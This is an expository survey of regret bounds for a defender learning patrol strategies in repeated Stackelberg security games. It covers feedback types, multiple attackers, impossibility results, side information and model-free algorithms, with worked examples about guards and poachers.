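With five targets and two types, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 11,500 rounds, ignoring constants here and below. This overstates the number of rounds needed when the roster is simple. If one guard can go to any of the five targets, the list has at most 12,650 corners. The logarithm of that number is about 9, compared with 115 in the general formula, so about 950 rounds would be enough.

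Daskalakis and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Learning in Auctions*, apply a different algorithm to the same game and get a regret bound that does not depend on the number of targets. With k attacker types and T rounds, the defender's regret is at most 2√(kT) when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and at most twice that when they lie between −1 and 1. On the wider scale, with two types, the average regret is at most 0.1 after 3,200 rounds. The bound depends on the number of types and not the number of targets because the defender is uncertain only about which type will attack.

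The bound of Balcan and colleagues also holds when an adversary picks each attacker after seeing all the defender's past commitments and the probabilities she is about to draw from, as long as he doesn't know the result of the draw. If she doesn't know the number of rounds T in advance, she can guess it and double the guess whenever she runs past it, which increases the bound by only a constant factor.

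She still has to play the commitment she draws, because the guarantee doesn't cover playing the weighted average of her list. Averaging helped her in the earlier example with 0.5 and 0.8, but it can also hurt. Suppose she faces type A and gives equal weight to 0.6 and 0.8. Her loss is 0.4 at p = 0.6 and 0.8 at p = 0.8, so her expected loss from drawing one of them is 0.6. If she plays their average, p = 0.7, her loss is 0.7.

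The attacker must also be able to see which commitment the defender has drawn, and surveillance takes time. Balcan and colleagues suggest the Follow the Lazy Leader algorithm, which keeps each commitment for about √T rounds on average, or about 100 rounds when T is 10,000. This gives attackers time to study each commitment, and the guarantee still holds if they respond badly to a new one at first.

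### When she sees only the target

Under attack-only feedback, the defender has to estimate what her other candidates would have lost, and there are far too many to play them all. Balcan and colleagues observe that every candidate's loss depends on the same k numbers, the shares of the types among the attackers. Estimating these shares therefore lets her estimate the loss of every candidate, including those she has never played.

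In the running example, the defender can tell which type attacked if she plays any p between 1/2 and 2/3. Suppose she divides time into blocks of 20 rounds, and 15 of the attackers in one block are of type A. She picks a round of the block at random and plays p = 0.6. With probability 3/4 she meets type A and sees an attack on target 1, so she estimates the share of type A as 1. Otherwise she estimates it as 0. Both estimates are far from the true share of 3/4, but on average they equal it. For the candidate p just below 2/3, she estimates a loss of 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 2/3 with probability 1/4, which averages to the true loss of 5/12.

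Multiplicative weights still works when the estimates are only right on average. The defender fixes her weights before she makes the estimate, so the errors can't systematically favour the candidates she is about to play. Noise does weaken the guarantee, because the regret bound grows with the range of the estimates.

Often no single commitment separates all the types. If we add a type C, who gains 3 at target 1 and 1 at target 2 and switches at 3/4, the three types can't all respond differently because there are only two targets. But all three types strike target 1 at p = 0.4, only A and C do at p = 0.6, and only C does at p = 0.7. The frequencies of these strikes give the combined share of A and C, the share of C, and the total, which is 1. The defender can get every other share she needs by subtraction. For example, the share of B is the total minus the combined share of A and C.

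In larger games, the defender might have to multiply an observation by a large number to get the share she wants, which would multiply its error as well. Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg had already solved this problem in work on network routing. They proved that one can always choose a set of observations, here at most k, from which each of the others can be calculated by multiplying the chosen ones by numbers between −1 and 1 and adding the results. This set is called a barycentric spanner. The commitments 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 give one for the three types, because every share that matters is either one of the observations or the difference between two. Balcan and colleagues show that with a barycentric spanner, the estimated losses stay between −nk and nk.

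The full method works as follows.

1. Divide the T rounds into Z blocks of equal length.
2. In each block, pick k rounds at random for exploration. Play the k commitments of the spanner in these rounds, in random order, and note each time whether the attacker struck one particular target.
3. In all other rounds, draw a commitment from the current weights.
4. At the end of the block, estimate the average loss of every candidate and update the weights.

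During exploration, the defender needs to watch only one target at a time. Balcan and colleagues point out that this suits wildlife protection, where patrols and drones can look for signs of poaching only in particular areas.

The number of blocks is a compromise. Exploration can cost about 1 per exploring round, or kZ in total, which favours few blocks. But with few blocks she rarely updates her weights. Multiplicative weights with Z updates has a regret proportional to √Z, counted in blocks. Each block lasts T/Z rounds, so this comes to T/√Z. The two costs balance when Z is proportional to T^(2/3), and both are then proportional to T^(2/3) as well. With the factors for targets and types, the bound is

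O(T^(2/3) nk log^(1/3) nk).

For five targets and two types, ignoring constants, the average regret takes about 2.3 million rounds to fall to 0.1 under attack-only feedback. The defender explores in two rounds of each 20-round block. At one attack a day, this would take more than 6,000 years, compared with 31 years for the 11,500 rounds needed under type feedback. To halve the average regret, she needs four times as many rounds under type feedback and eight times as many under attack-only feedback. These are upper bounds for the worst possible order of attackers, so she may do much better in practice. *Meta-Learning in Games* (Harris, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2023) also proves better bounds for a defender who plays a series of security games, if the best commitments in those games are similar.

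The factor nk in the bound is too small. Balcan and colleagues derive it from a regret bound that grows with the square root of the range of the losses. But doubling every loss also doubles the regret, so that regret bound must grow in proportion to the range. With that correction, their argument gives a factor of (nk)^(4/3), and the 2.3 million rounds become 23 million. The dependence on T stays the same.

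The attack-only guarantee also requires the adversary to fix the whole sequence of attackers before the game starts. A randomly chosen round gives a fair sample of a block only if later attackers don't react to earlier rounds. Balcan and colleagues left open whether a defender with attack-only feedback could achieve similar bounds against an adaptive adversary.

### Getting back to √T

With the block method, the defender learns nothing from the attacks she observes in 18 of the 20 rounds. Yet each attack provides some information about the k unknown shares, and every candidate's loss is a known linear combination of those shares. Problems with this structure are called linear bandits, and some algorithms for them use information from every round.

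In 2023 Martino Bernasconi and colleagues applied linear bandits to a related problem, Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what information to reveal to receivers who then act on it. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting rate as √(T log T) against an adversarial sequence. It reports a rate of √T log T for a 2025 paper by Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues on Stackelberg games in which the players also receive side information.

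Chen and colleagues remove the remaining factors of log T in a preprint. Their defender starts from a list of corners, much as before. Each corner has a payoff against each type, and she chooses at most k corners as basis commitments, from which she can work out the payoffs of all the others, again with multipliers between −1 and 1. In most rounds she draws a commitment according to the current weights, but in a small fraction she draws a basis commitment instead. She uses the payoff from each round to estimate the losses of the basis commitments, and from these the losses of every corner. She counts rarer kinds of observation more heavily, which keeps the estimates right on average. She then updates the weights immediately instead of waiting for the end of a block.

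With five targets, two attacker types and one guard, the defender explores in about 1.3 percent of 60,000 rounds under their formula, compared with about a third under Balcan and colleagues' method.

For one attacker per round who strikes one target, the best bound Chen and colleagues prove is 4√(kT log N), where N is the number of corners. In the same example, with payoffs between −1 and 1, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 30,000 rounds, including constants. Multiplicative weights with type feedback needs about 15,000 rounds by the same calculation. Not knowing who struck therefore multiplies the number of rounds by 2 in this example, rather than by 200 as the earlier bounds suggested, and by k in general.

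No algorithm can improve on √T regret in this model, even with type feedback. Chen and colleagues prove this with a game in which all attackers are of the same type but strike either one target or two, depending on a coin toss. The difference in total payoff between two fixed commitments moves up or down at random each round. After T rounds, one of them is typically ahead by about √T through luck alone, and the defender could not have known in advance which it would be.

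### Several attackers at once

All the bounds for the basic game assume one attacker per round. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which m attackers respond to the same commitment. Each attacker has one of k types, and the types are drawn at random from an unknown distribution rather than chosen by an adversary. The defender knows the payoffs of every type.

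With ten attackers of two types each, there are 1,024 possible combinations of types, and with twenty there are more than a million. Estimating the probability of each would take a very long time, but the defender only needs to know how well each commitment does on average, and a modest sample of attacks is enough to estimate that for all commitments at once. Personnat and colleagues show that under type feedback she can play whichever commitment would have done best so far. If she has r pure strategies (rosters, in a security game), her regret is at most of order √(rT log(mknT)), which hardly grows with the number of attackers. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(min(r, mk) T).

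Learning is much harder when the defender sees only the attacks. One of their algorithms treats each piece of the commitment space as a slot machine with an unknown payout. All commitments in a piece draw the same attacks, so trying one gives information about the others. Like the tree search of Marecki and colleagues, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of options it has seldom tried, then plays the piece with the highest total. Its regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the factor multiplying √T can be enormous. With twenty attackers, two types, three targets and three rosters, that factor is about 12,000, and the bound is no better than the largest possible loss until T reaches about 3 billion. Their other algorithm, based on linear bandits, has a factor of k^m, which is about a million in the same example.

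Chen and colleagues avoid this explosion by assuming that the damage from different attacks adds up. The defender then only needs to know how many attackers of each type came, not which ones came together. In the model of Personnat and colleagues, by contrast, the leader's payoff may depend on the whole combination of actions, so two simultaneous strikes could be far worse than two separate ones. Chen and colleagues allow up to C attackers per round, each striking up to F targets, and let an adversary vary both numbers as well as the types. The defender's regret grows in proportion to C, so if C attackers come every round, the regret per attack doesn't grow with C.

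The table gives the rates proved in each paper, without constant factors. N is again the number of corners, and the factor nk in the T^(2/3) bound is as published.

| Paper | Attackers | Feedback | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues | One per round, any order | Type | √(T n²k log nk) |
| Daskalakis and Syrgkanis | One per round, any order | Type | √(kT) |
| Balcan and colleagues | One per round, order fixed in advance | Attack-only | T^(2/3) nk log^(1/3) nk |
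| Personnat and colleagues | m per round, types drawn at random | Type | The smaller of √(rT log(mknT)) and √(k^m T) |
| Personnat and colleagues | m per round, types drawn at random | Attack-only | The smaller of √(m^r k^r n^(2r) r T log T) and k^m √T log T |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to C per round, each striking up to F targets, any order | Type | CF √(k(F + 1)T) |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to C per round, each striking up to F targets, order fixed in advance | Attack-only | CF √(kFT log N) |

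Other papers' summaries of these results can mislead. Personnat and colleagues say the 2015 algorithms of Balcan and colleagues have √T regret, but this is true only under type feedback. Chen and colleagues list the attack-only result of Personnat and colleagues as √(T log T), omitting both the alternative bound and the very large factors.

Personnat and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their approach also works against an adversary. The defender would use one no-regret algorithm to choose a piece and another to choose a commitment inside it. The algorithms of Chen and colleagues already handle an adversary, but only when damage is additive.

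### The cost of computing

A regret bound that contains log N can be small even when N, the number of corners, is enormous, but the defender still has to store a weight for every corner. With two types and one guard, going from five targets to ten raises the limit on the number of corners from 12,650 to about 1.9 trillion. The logarithm of that limit only triples, so she needs about three times as many rounds, but about 150 million times as much memory. Balcan and colleagues' method for attack-only feedback also has to search through exponentially many pieces to find a spanner. They say that they aimed to minimise regret and did not address computing time.

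Some of this computing time is unavoidable. Balcan and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best commitment in a security game can be NP-hard even against a single known type, so probably no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For Stackelberg games in general, the best commitment against a single type is easy to compute. With several types, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard when the number of leader actions can grow. If that number stays small, Personnat and colleagues show that an algorithm can list all the non-empty pieces in polynomial time by stepping from each one to its neighbours, and then solve one linear program per piece.

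Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that a learning algorithm can't avoid the hard problem by improving gradually if the problem is hard even to approximate. If an efficient no-regret algorithm existed, one could run it on a long random sequence of attackers drawn from any given distribution. Its average payoff would have to come close to that of the best fixed commitment, which would give an approximate answer to the hard problem. They carry out the full argument for bidding in auctions, where they also prove that approximation is hard. For security games they cite only a proof of NP-hardness, which doesn't by itself rule out an efficient approximation.

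The practical response is to separate learning from optimisation. An optimisation oracle, which is any program that takes a list of attackers and returns the best commitment against that list, handles the optimisation. It may be slow in the worst case but fast on the games that come up in practice. The learner then only has to choose which list to give it.

Under Follow the Leader, the defender plays her best response to the list of past attackers. This works for Personnat and colleagues because their types are random, but an adversary can exploit it. In the running example, the defender would play 1/2 when type A has made up at most half the attacks so far, and just below 2/3 otherwise. Whenever she is about to play 1/2, the adversary sends type A and she loses 1/2. Type A is now in the majority, so she next plays just below 2/3. The adversary then sends type B, and she loses 2/3. The counts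 are level again and the cycle repeats. Her average loss is 7/12, while a fixed commitment of 1/2 would have lost an average of only 1/2. Her regret is therefore T/12, which grows in proportion to T.

Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prevent this by adding invented attacks to the list. For each type, the defender tosses a coin that comes up heads with a small probability h. She adds one invented attack by that type for every tail and stops at the first head. She then asks the oracle for the best commitment against both the real and invented attacks. Over 10,000 rounds with two types, she invents about 70 attacks of each type on average, but the numbers vary so much that the adversary can no longer predict which side of the balance she will be on.

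Their proof compares the defender with an imaginary one who can add today's attack to the list before choosing today's commitment. The imaginary defender's regret is at most k/h over the whole game, all of it due to the invented attacks. The real defender's list is one attack shorter. Adding or removing one attack of a given type changes the probability of any particular total by a factor of only 1 − h, so she loses at most h more per round, or hT overall. With h = √(k/T), the two bounds add up to 2√(kT). Over 10,000 rounds with two types, this is about 283, compared with about 833 for Follow the Leader against the adversary in the example.

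Chen and colleagues use a similar method for type feedback and also build the oracle. It is a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The 0-1 variables record which targets each type would strike for each number of simultaneous strikes, and the constraints force these choices to be best responses. With five targets, five types and up to three strikes, there are only 75 of these variables, but checking every possible pattern of responses separately could require about 778 million (60^5) linear programs. Chen and colleagues report that a standard solver was substantially faster than enumeration on the larger games they tried. They have no such shortcut for attack-only feedback, where their algorithm still keeps a weight for every corner.

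They tested both algorithms in simulation. For type feedback, one test used two types and a sequence of attackers designed to exploit Follow the Leader, and another used five targets, five types and random attackers. The attack-only test had two targets and two types. The mix of attackers changed every 250 rounds, but the same commitment remained the best on average, so a defender who had found it never had to switch. In all the tests, the attackers responded exactly as the model predicted from the defender's list of payoffs.

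## When can no algorithm achieve low regret?

The guarantees against changing attackers all require a list of k attacker types whose payoffs the defender knows, and they weaken as the list grows. For example, the bound of 2√(kT) from Daskalakis and Syrgkanis is no better than the largest possible loss once k reaches T/4. Balcan and colleagues proved in 2015 that no algorithm can achieve low regret without such a list, using a game in which every defender does badly.

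### An adversary who keeps halving

The game has three targets and one guard. The defender loses 1 if an attacker strikes target 1 or target 3, guarded or not, and loses nothing if he strikes target 2. The guard matters only because his position can steer attackers towards target 2. The defender never gains by guarding target 2, so her coverage is (p, 0, 1 − p) and she only has to choose p, the probability of guarding target 1.

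Each attacker strikes target 2 when p lies in a certain interval. Below that interval he strikes target 1, which has too little cover, and above it he strikes target 3. Suppose he gains 1 from striking target 1 or 3 unguarded, loses 1 if caught at target 1, loses 3 if caught at target 3, and gets nothing at target 2. He then expects 1 − 2p at target 1 and 4p − 3 at target 3. Neither is positive when p is between 1/2 and 3/4, so he strikes target 2 in that interval. By varying the two penalties, an adversary can create an attacker with almost any interval.

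The adversary tosses a coin before each round. The first attacker's interval is either the lower or the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, and each later attacker's interval is one half of the previous attacker's. Three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Two possible intervals | Coin picks | Defender plays | Target struck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1/2, or 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 | p = 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
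| 2 | 1/2 to 3/4, or 3/4 to 1 | 1/2 to 3/4 | p = 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 to 5/8, or 5/8 to 3/4 | 5/8 to 3/4 | p = 0.7 | 2 | 0 |

Any p she plays lies in at most one of the two halves, so she guesses wrong with probability at least 1/2. Over T rounds she expects to lose at least T/2. But each interval lies inside the one before it, so any p in the last interval would have sent every attacker to target 2. In the table, p = 0.7 would have lost nothing in any of the three rounds.

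Her regret is therefore at least T/2 on average over the coin tosses. So for any algorithm, at least one sequence of attackers causes regret of at least T/2, and the adversary could have fixed that sequence in advance. This step is known as Yao's minimax principle. Type feedback doesn't help the defender, because it reveals each attacker's exact interval only after he strikes, and the next coin toss doesn't depend on that interval.

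The proof depends on how attackers break ties. At p = 1/2, the attacker whose interval is the upper half is indifferent between targets 1 and 2, and Balcan and colleagues have him choose target 1. If all attackers broke ties in the defender's favour, she could play the midpoint every round and lose nothing. The adversary can prevent this by using the outer thirds of each interval instead of the halves, because no coverage then suits both possible attackers. The result also holds if the guard can prevent damage. If the adversary starts from the interval between 1/4 and 3/4, the guard is absent from the attacked target with probability at least 1/4 after every wrong guess, so the defender's regret is still at least T/8.

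A more serious limitation is that the adversary needs 2^(T+1) − 2 types for a game of T rounds, or about 2 million for 20 rounds, although only T of them ever appear. If the number of types is fixed, the adversary eventually runs out of halvings. In this game, k types divide the range of p into at most 2k + 1 stretches within which no attacker changes his target, so the defender can run multiplicative weights with one candidate per stretch. With a million types and 10,000 rounds, her regret is at most about 760, or 0.08 per round. *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2025) accordingly cites the 2015 theorem as proof that learning is impossible with infinitely many types.

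The attackers must also respond to very small differences in coverage. If p is the share of each day that the guard spends at target 1, the harmless interval in round 20 is less than a tenth of a second wide. If no attacker could distinguish coverages less than 1/1000 apart, the adversary could keep halving the interval for only about ten rounds. So no guarantee can cover every conceivable attacker, but a defender may still do well against attackers who observe her less precisely.

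### Random attackers whose payoffs are unknown

Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues find in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) that the defender's problem can be extremely hard under attack-only feedback, even when attackers arrive at random from a fixed population. The defender in their setting doesn't know what any of the attackers want.

The proof uses a family of general Stackelberg games in which the leader has three actions and the follower has four. The leader earns 1 if the follower chooses his fourth action and 0 otherwise. A commitment divides the leader's probability among her three actions, so the possible commitments form a triangle. Cutting each side into 2^B equal parts produces 2^(2B) small triangles, and each game in the family has one small triangle that contains all the good commitments.

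The follower belongs to one of three equally likely types. Inside the good triangle, all three types choose the fourth action. Outside it, each type chooses a different one of the other three actions, because types 2 and 3 have the same preferences as type 1 but with the labels of these actions rotated. So wherever the leader plays outside the good triangle, she sees action 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. She learns nothing from a failed attempt about which way to move, so she can't use bisection. She can only keep trying new places, and it is most efficient to try the corners of the small triangles, because up to six triangles meet at each corner.

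With B = 10, there are 1,048,576 small triangles. After about 43,700 rounds, the leader has ruled out at most a quarter of them, so with probability at least 3/4 she has earned nothing. The best commitment would have earned 1 in every round, so her expected regret is at least about 32,800.

Bollini and colleagues state that, in general, some games force a regret of order 2^(2L) over a comparable number of rounds, where L is again the number of bits per payoff. For 32-bit payoffs, they give the figure 2^64. This exponent is too large. Their proof sets B equal to L divided by a constant, then treats 2^(2B) and 2^(2L) as the same order. If the payoffs are written as fractions with denominator 2^(B+1), the numerator and denominator together take slightly more than 2B bits, so the number of triangles is closer to 2^L, or a few hundred million for 32-bit payoffs. The regret is still exponential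 in L, and a defender who faces one attack a day still has no realistic chance of finding the right triangle.

The theorem rules out a regret bound that grows only polynomially with L, but it doesn't exclude low regret once T is far larger than the number of triangles. With B = 10, for example, the leader can test all 525,825 corners once and then stay in the good triangle for ever. Her regret never exceeds 525,825, which is about 0.005 per round after 100 million rounds. Bollini and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that no-regret learning is unattainable under attack-only feedback, but they haven't shown this in the usual sense of the term, where the game stays fixed while T grows.

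The hard games are also not security games. In a security game, whether a post covers target 1 doesn't depend on which attacker comes. If the leader's three actions are treated as three posts for a single guard, type 1 fits this model for many of the small triangles, because his payoff at target 1 depends only on the guard's time at post 1 and falls as that time increases. But the rotation makes type 2's payoff at target 1 depend on the guard's time at a different post, so no choice of posts can produce both types' payoffs.

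A good commitment is also much harder to hide in the simplest security games. In the three-target game from the halving argument, target 1 becomes less attractive and target 3 more attractive as p rises, so an attacker can only move from target 1 to 2 or 3, or from 2 to 3. Suppose half of all attackers strike target 2 when p is in one narrow interval, and none do outside it. The share of attackers who strike target 1 must then fall by at least half across that interval. The defender can find this drop by bisection if she repeats each coverage often enough to estimate the share. This argument covers only one guard and three targets, so it is unclear whether larger security games can be as hard as the games in the proof.

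### Learning from labelled attacks

The defender avoids this difficulty if she learns which type attacked, even if she sees only a label and knows nothing about that type's payoffs. In the game with the hidden triangle, the leader could then use type 1's responses alone to find the boundaries of his regions, as if he were the only follower. Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for any number of types k. It runs in epochs, each with an error tolerance ε, which is 1/k in the first epoch.

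1. Play any commitment still under consideration for about 1/ε² rounds and count how often each type appears. This gives the share of each type to within ε.
2. For every type with an estimated share of at least 2ε, map the best-response regions with the single-attacker method of Bacchiocchi and colleagues, unless an earlier epoch has already done so. Repeat each query until the right type responds, as Letchford and colleagues suggested, which takes about 1/ε rounds.
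3. Estimate the average payoff of every commitment still under consideration, ignoring the rarer types. Discard those that fall short of the best by more than a certain multiple of kε.
4. Halve ε and return to step 1.

The leader can ignore the rarer types because a type that makes up at most 3ε of the followers can change her average payoff by at most 3ε. Step 3 keeps the loss from exploration small because every query in the next epoch uses a commitment that is already close to the best.

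Each time ε halves, the counting in step 1 takes four times as many rounds, but each of those rounds adds at most half as much regret. Regret therefore roughly doubles when the number of rounds quadruples, so it grows as √T. The full bound is the sum of a term of order k²√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a region-mapping term that hardly grows with T.

However, the mapping term can be very large. With three rosters, three targets, two types and ten-bit payoffs, the formula for step 2 gives more than 2 billion rounds, before constants and logarithms. The bound is polynomial only if the number of rosters is fixed, and the lower bound of Peng and colleagues shows that this restriction is unavoidable in general Stackelberg games. Security games may allow a better bound, but the fast methods for them rely on leaving some targets completely uncovered, and step 3 may already have discarded the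 commitments that leave targets uncovered.

The algorithm also needs the same types to recur in stable proportions. The defender in the halving game received type feedback too, but no type appeared twice.

### Clues before the attack

A defender often knows something about the coming round before she commits, for example that a terminal is unusually crowded or that rangers have found tyre tracks near a herd. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (Harris, Wu and Balcan, 2024) adds such clues to the model. Both players see the clue, the defender commits, and the attacker responds to the clue and the commitment. The defender knows the payoffs of all k attacker types. The benchmark is now the best fixed policy, a rule that assigns a coverage to each clue.

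If an adversary chooses both the clues and the attackers, regret can grow in proportion to T even with only two known types and type feedback. Suppose rangers can guard either the north or the south of a park. Northern poachers always strike the north and southern poachers the south, and the rangers lose 1 if the struck area is unguarded. The clue is the level of a river, between 0 and 1. Northern poachers come when the river is above a cutoff the rangers don't know, and southern poachers come otherwise.

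The adversary can now halve the range of possible cutoffs each day by setting the river level at the midpoint of the range and tossing a coin to choose where the poacher goes. On the first day the river is at 0.5 and the poacher goes north, so the cutoff is below 0.5. On the second day the river is at 0.25 and the poacher goes south, so the cutoff is at least 0.25. On the third day the river is at 0.375 and the poacher goes north, so the cutoff is below 0.375. However the rangers divide their time, they lose 1/2 per round on average. But guarding the north whenever the river is above 0.3, and the south otherwise, would have stopped all three poachers. The rangers' regret is again about T/2.

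Harris and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that an algorithm with low regret in this game could also solve online linear thresholding, in which a learner guesses on which side of an unknown cutoff each new number lies. That problem is known to be impossible to solve when an adversary picks the numbers.

The rangers do no worse here than they would without the river's clue. Without it, if the poachers came in the same random order, the best fixed coverage would also lose about 1/2 per round, so the rangers' regret would be small. Their regret is high here only because the benchmark is much better. If the clues don't affect anyone's payoffs, a defender who ignores them keeps her earlier guarantee against the best fixed coverage.

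Low regret is possible again if either the clues or the attacker types arrive at random. If the types are random, the defender can use Follow the Leader, taking the current clue into account, and her regret is at most of order k√(T log T).

If the clues are random and an adversary picks the types without seeing the current clue, the defender runs multiplicative weights over policies instead. Each policy assumes a particular mix of types, such as 30 percent northern poachers, and prescribes the best coverage for that mix given the clue. If every share is a multiple of 1/T, there are at most (T + 1)^k policies. The logarithm of that number is about k log T, so her regret is of order √(kT log T).

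These bounds assume type feedback. When the defender sees only which target was attacked, Harris and colleagues get regret of order T^(2/3), and only if the clue affects her payoffs but not the attackers'. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues use linear bandits to remove this restriction and reduce the regret to order k√T log T if the types are random, or k^2.5 √T log T if the clues are random.

In all of these cases, though, the clue matters only because it changes the payoffs, as when a crowded terminal makes an attack more damaging. It can't help the defender predict who is coming. Harris and colleagues point out that their assumptions exclude learning about the attacker's type from the clue, which is how rangers would want to use tyre tracks.

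*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2025) studies clues that do predict the type. It assumes that an unknown rule determines the type exactly from the clue, that the defender has a list of rules that includes the right one, and that she sees the type after each attack. One measure of how hard such a list is to learn is its Littlestone dimension, the largest number of rounds for which an adversary can choose clues so that two answers are still possible each time, whatever the earlier answers were. For a cutoff that may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite. If the river gauge has only 1,000 levels, the dimension is nine, and rangers who always go with the majority of the cutoffs still possible would guess wrongly at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

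The Littlestone dimension can greatly exaggerate the difficulty because it ignores payoffs. Two types may be hard to tell apart but require almost the same coverage, so confusing them does little harm. Balcan, Fragkia and Harris define a Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension that takes the leader's losses into account, and prove that it determines the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee. They also show that a leader can learn to play optimally in some games where the ordinary Littlestone dimension is infinite. But their guarantees require a rule with no exceptions, and real clues are rarely so reliable. For example, tracks that point to the right poacher nine times out of ten would not satisfy the assumption.

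The table lists what the defender must know or observe to achieve low regret. "Any order" means an adversary may choose the sequence. The rates omit factors that depend on the size of the game and, except in the first row, logarithmic factors.

| Known in advance | Attackers | Seen after each attack | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General limits on the attacker's payoffs | The same one every round | Target | About n log T in security games |
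| Payoffs of all k types | Any order | Type or target | About √T |
| No payoffs | Random, from k types | Type | About √T if there are few rosters |
| No payoffs | Random, from k types | Target | Exponential in L in some general Stackelberg games |
| No limit on the possible types | Any order | Type | At least T/2 in some games |
| Payoffs of all k types, plus a clue each round | Clues or types random, the other in any order | Type or target | About √T |
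| Payoffs of all k types, plus a clue each round | Clues and types both in any order | Type or target | Proportional to T in some games |

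## What can be guaranteed with no model of the attacker at all?

The guarantees so far all assume that the attacker best-responds to the coverage he sees, and that he either keeps the same payoffs throughout or belongs to one of a limited number of types. *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2016) assumes none of this. The attacker may plan carefully, strike at random or follow no recognisable rule, and he may react to anything that happened in earlier rounds. The defender doesn't know his payoffs, or even her own, before she starts. She can still achieve low regret, but only low external regret, which treats the attacks as fixed and ignores how they might have changed if she had defended differently.

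In this version, the defender has k guards for n targets, and the attacker strikes up to m targets at once. Both sides move at the same time, so the attacker can't see where the guards are that day. He may still know the probabilities she uses to place them, because the guarantee allows his choice to depend on the whole history of play. The defender sees only what happens at the targets she visits, which is less than she sees under attack-only feedback. If a poacher sets a snare in an area that no ranger visits that day, she never learns of it.

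Payoffs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If the attacker strikes a target, a guard there improves the defender's payoff by between 0 and 1, and Xu and colleagues treat this improvement as a reward. Her payoff in a round is the reward she collects plus the payoff she would have received from the same attacks with no guards. Guards can't change that second amount, so her best patrol against a fixed list of attacks is the one that collects the most reward.

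### Follow the Perturbed Leader with Uniform Exploration

The algorithm is in the same family as Daskalakis and Syrgkanis's method, which adds invented attacks to the record. The "leader" in its name is the patrol with the best record so far, not the defender.

1. For each target, keep an estimate of the total reward that a guard stationed there from the start would have collected. All estimates begin at zero.
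2. With a small probability γ, ignore the estimates, pick a target uniformly at random, and send a patrol that covers it.
3. Otherwise, add random noise to every estimate and send the patrol whose targets have the highest total.
4. At each target visited, multiply the observed reward by an estimate of 1/p, where p was the probability of visiting that target in this round. Add the result to the target's running total.

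Step 4 corrects for the rounds in which the defender didn't visit a target and so couldn't observe it. Suppose she visits a target one round in ten, and stopping an attack there is always worth 0.6. She credits the target with 6 when she visits and 0 otherwise, so her estimate averages the correct 0.6 per round.

The defender can estimate 1/p by simulating her own decision. p itself is hard to calculate because it depends on how the noise interacts with the choice of the best patrol. She repeats steps 2 and 3 on a computer, with fresh noise each time, and counts the tries until the simulated patrol visits the target. This count estimates 1/p for the same reason that someone who throws a die until it shows a six needs six throws on average, which is 1 divided by the probability of a six. If the simulated patrol hasn't visited the target after M tries, she stops and uses M as the count. Gergely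 Neu and Gábor Bartók devised this method, known as geometric resampling.

For example, suppose one guard protects three targets with estimates of 12, 10 and 3. The noise adds 2, 7 and 1, for totals of 14, 17 and 4, so the guard goes to target 2. He stops an attack there and earns a reward of 0.6. In the simulation, the guard next goes to target 2 on the third try. The defender therefore adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to the estimate for target 2, which becomes 11.8.

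The noise keeps her unpredictable, as the invented attacks did in the earlier method. The uniform patrols are needed because she collects rewards rather than suffering losses. Her total rises at the targets she visits and stays at zero at those she doesn't, so she may never discover that most of the attacks happen elsewhere. A learner who counts losses doesn't have this problem, because she leaves an action once it has done badly often enough and so eventually tries the others.

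The method needs only n running totals and a way to find the best patrol for given totals. With 100 targets, this takes far less computation than keeping a weight for every corner, as the method of Balcan and colleagues does. However, the defender has to judge how much harm each patrol prevented, which may be hard if she has never seen the patrolled target attacked while unguarded.

### What the bound promises

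The noise at each target comes from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η. Xu and colleagues bound the external regret after T rounds by

γmT + 2Tk e^(−Mγ/n) + k(ln n + 1)/η + ηmT min(m, k).

The first term is the cost of the uniform patrols, each of which may miss up to m in reward. The next covers the error from stopping the simulation after M tries. The third is the harm that noise can do by making a poor target look good. The last arises because the defender has to choose today's patrol before she can add today's rewards to the record. More noise means a smaller η, which raises the third term and lowers the last. With the best settings, the total is of order

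√(kmT min(m, k) log n).

In a game with 100 targets, ten guards and one attack per round, a defender playing 1,000 rounds sends a tenth of her patrols at random and may run up to about 9,200 simulations after each round. The bound, including its constants, is then 0.58 per round, and the most she can lose in a round is 1. The bound falls to 0.1 only after about 33,000 rounds, or 90 years of daily patrols.

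The proof of the last term also has a gap. It uses the fact that the rewards in one round add up to at most m, but applies this to the estimated rewards, which can be much larger. If the defender visits a target one time in fifty, she credits it with about fifty times the actual reward on each visit. More frequent uniform patrols would fix the proof by limiting the size of the estimates. Regret would still grow as √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, but the simplest fix multiplies the bound by at least √n, which is 10 for 100 targets.

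Xu and colleagues also compare the defender with someone who foresees each attack and sends the guards to the right places. They show that if any k of the n targets can be guarded together, the algorithm collects at least k/n of that person's reward, minus the regret bound. This is because the k targets with the most available reward over the whole game must hold at least k/n of the total, and the algorithm does nearly as well as a patrol that always covers them.

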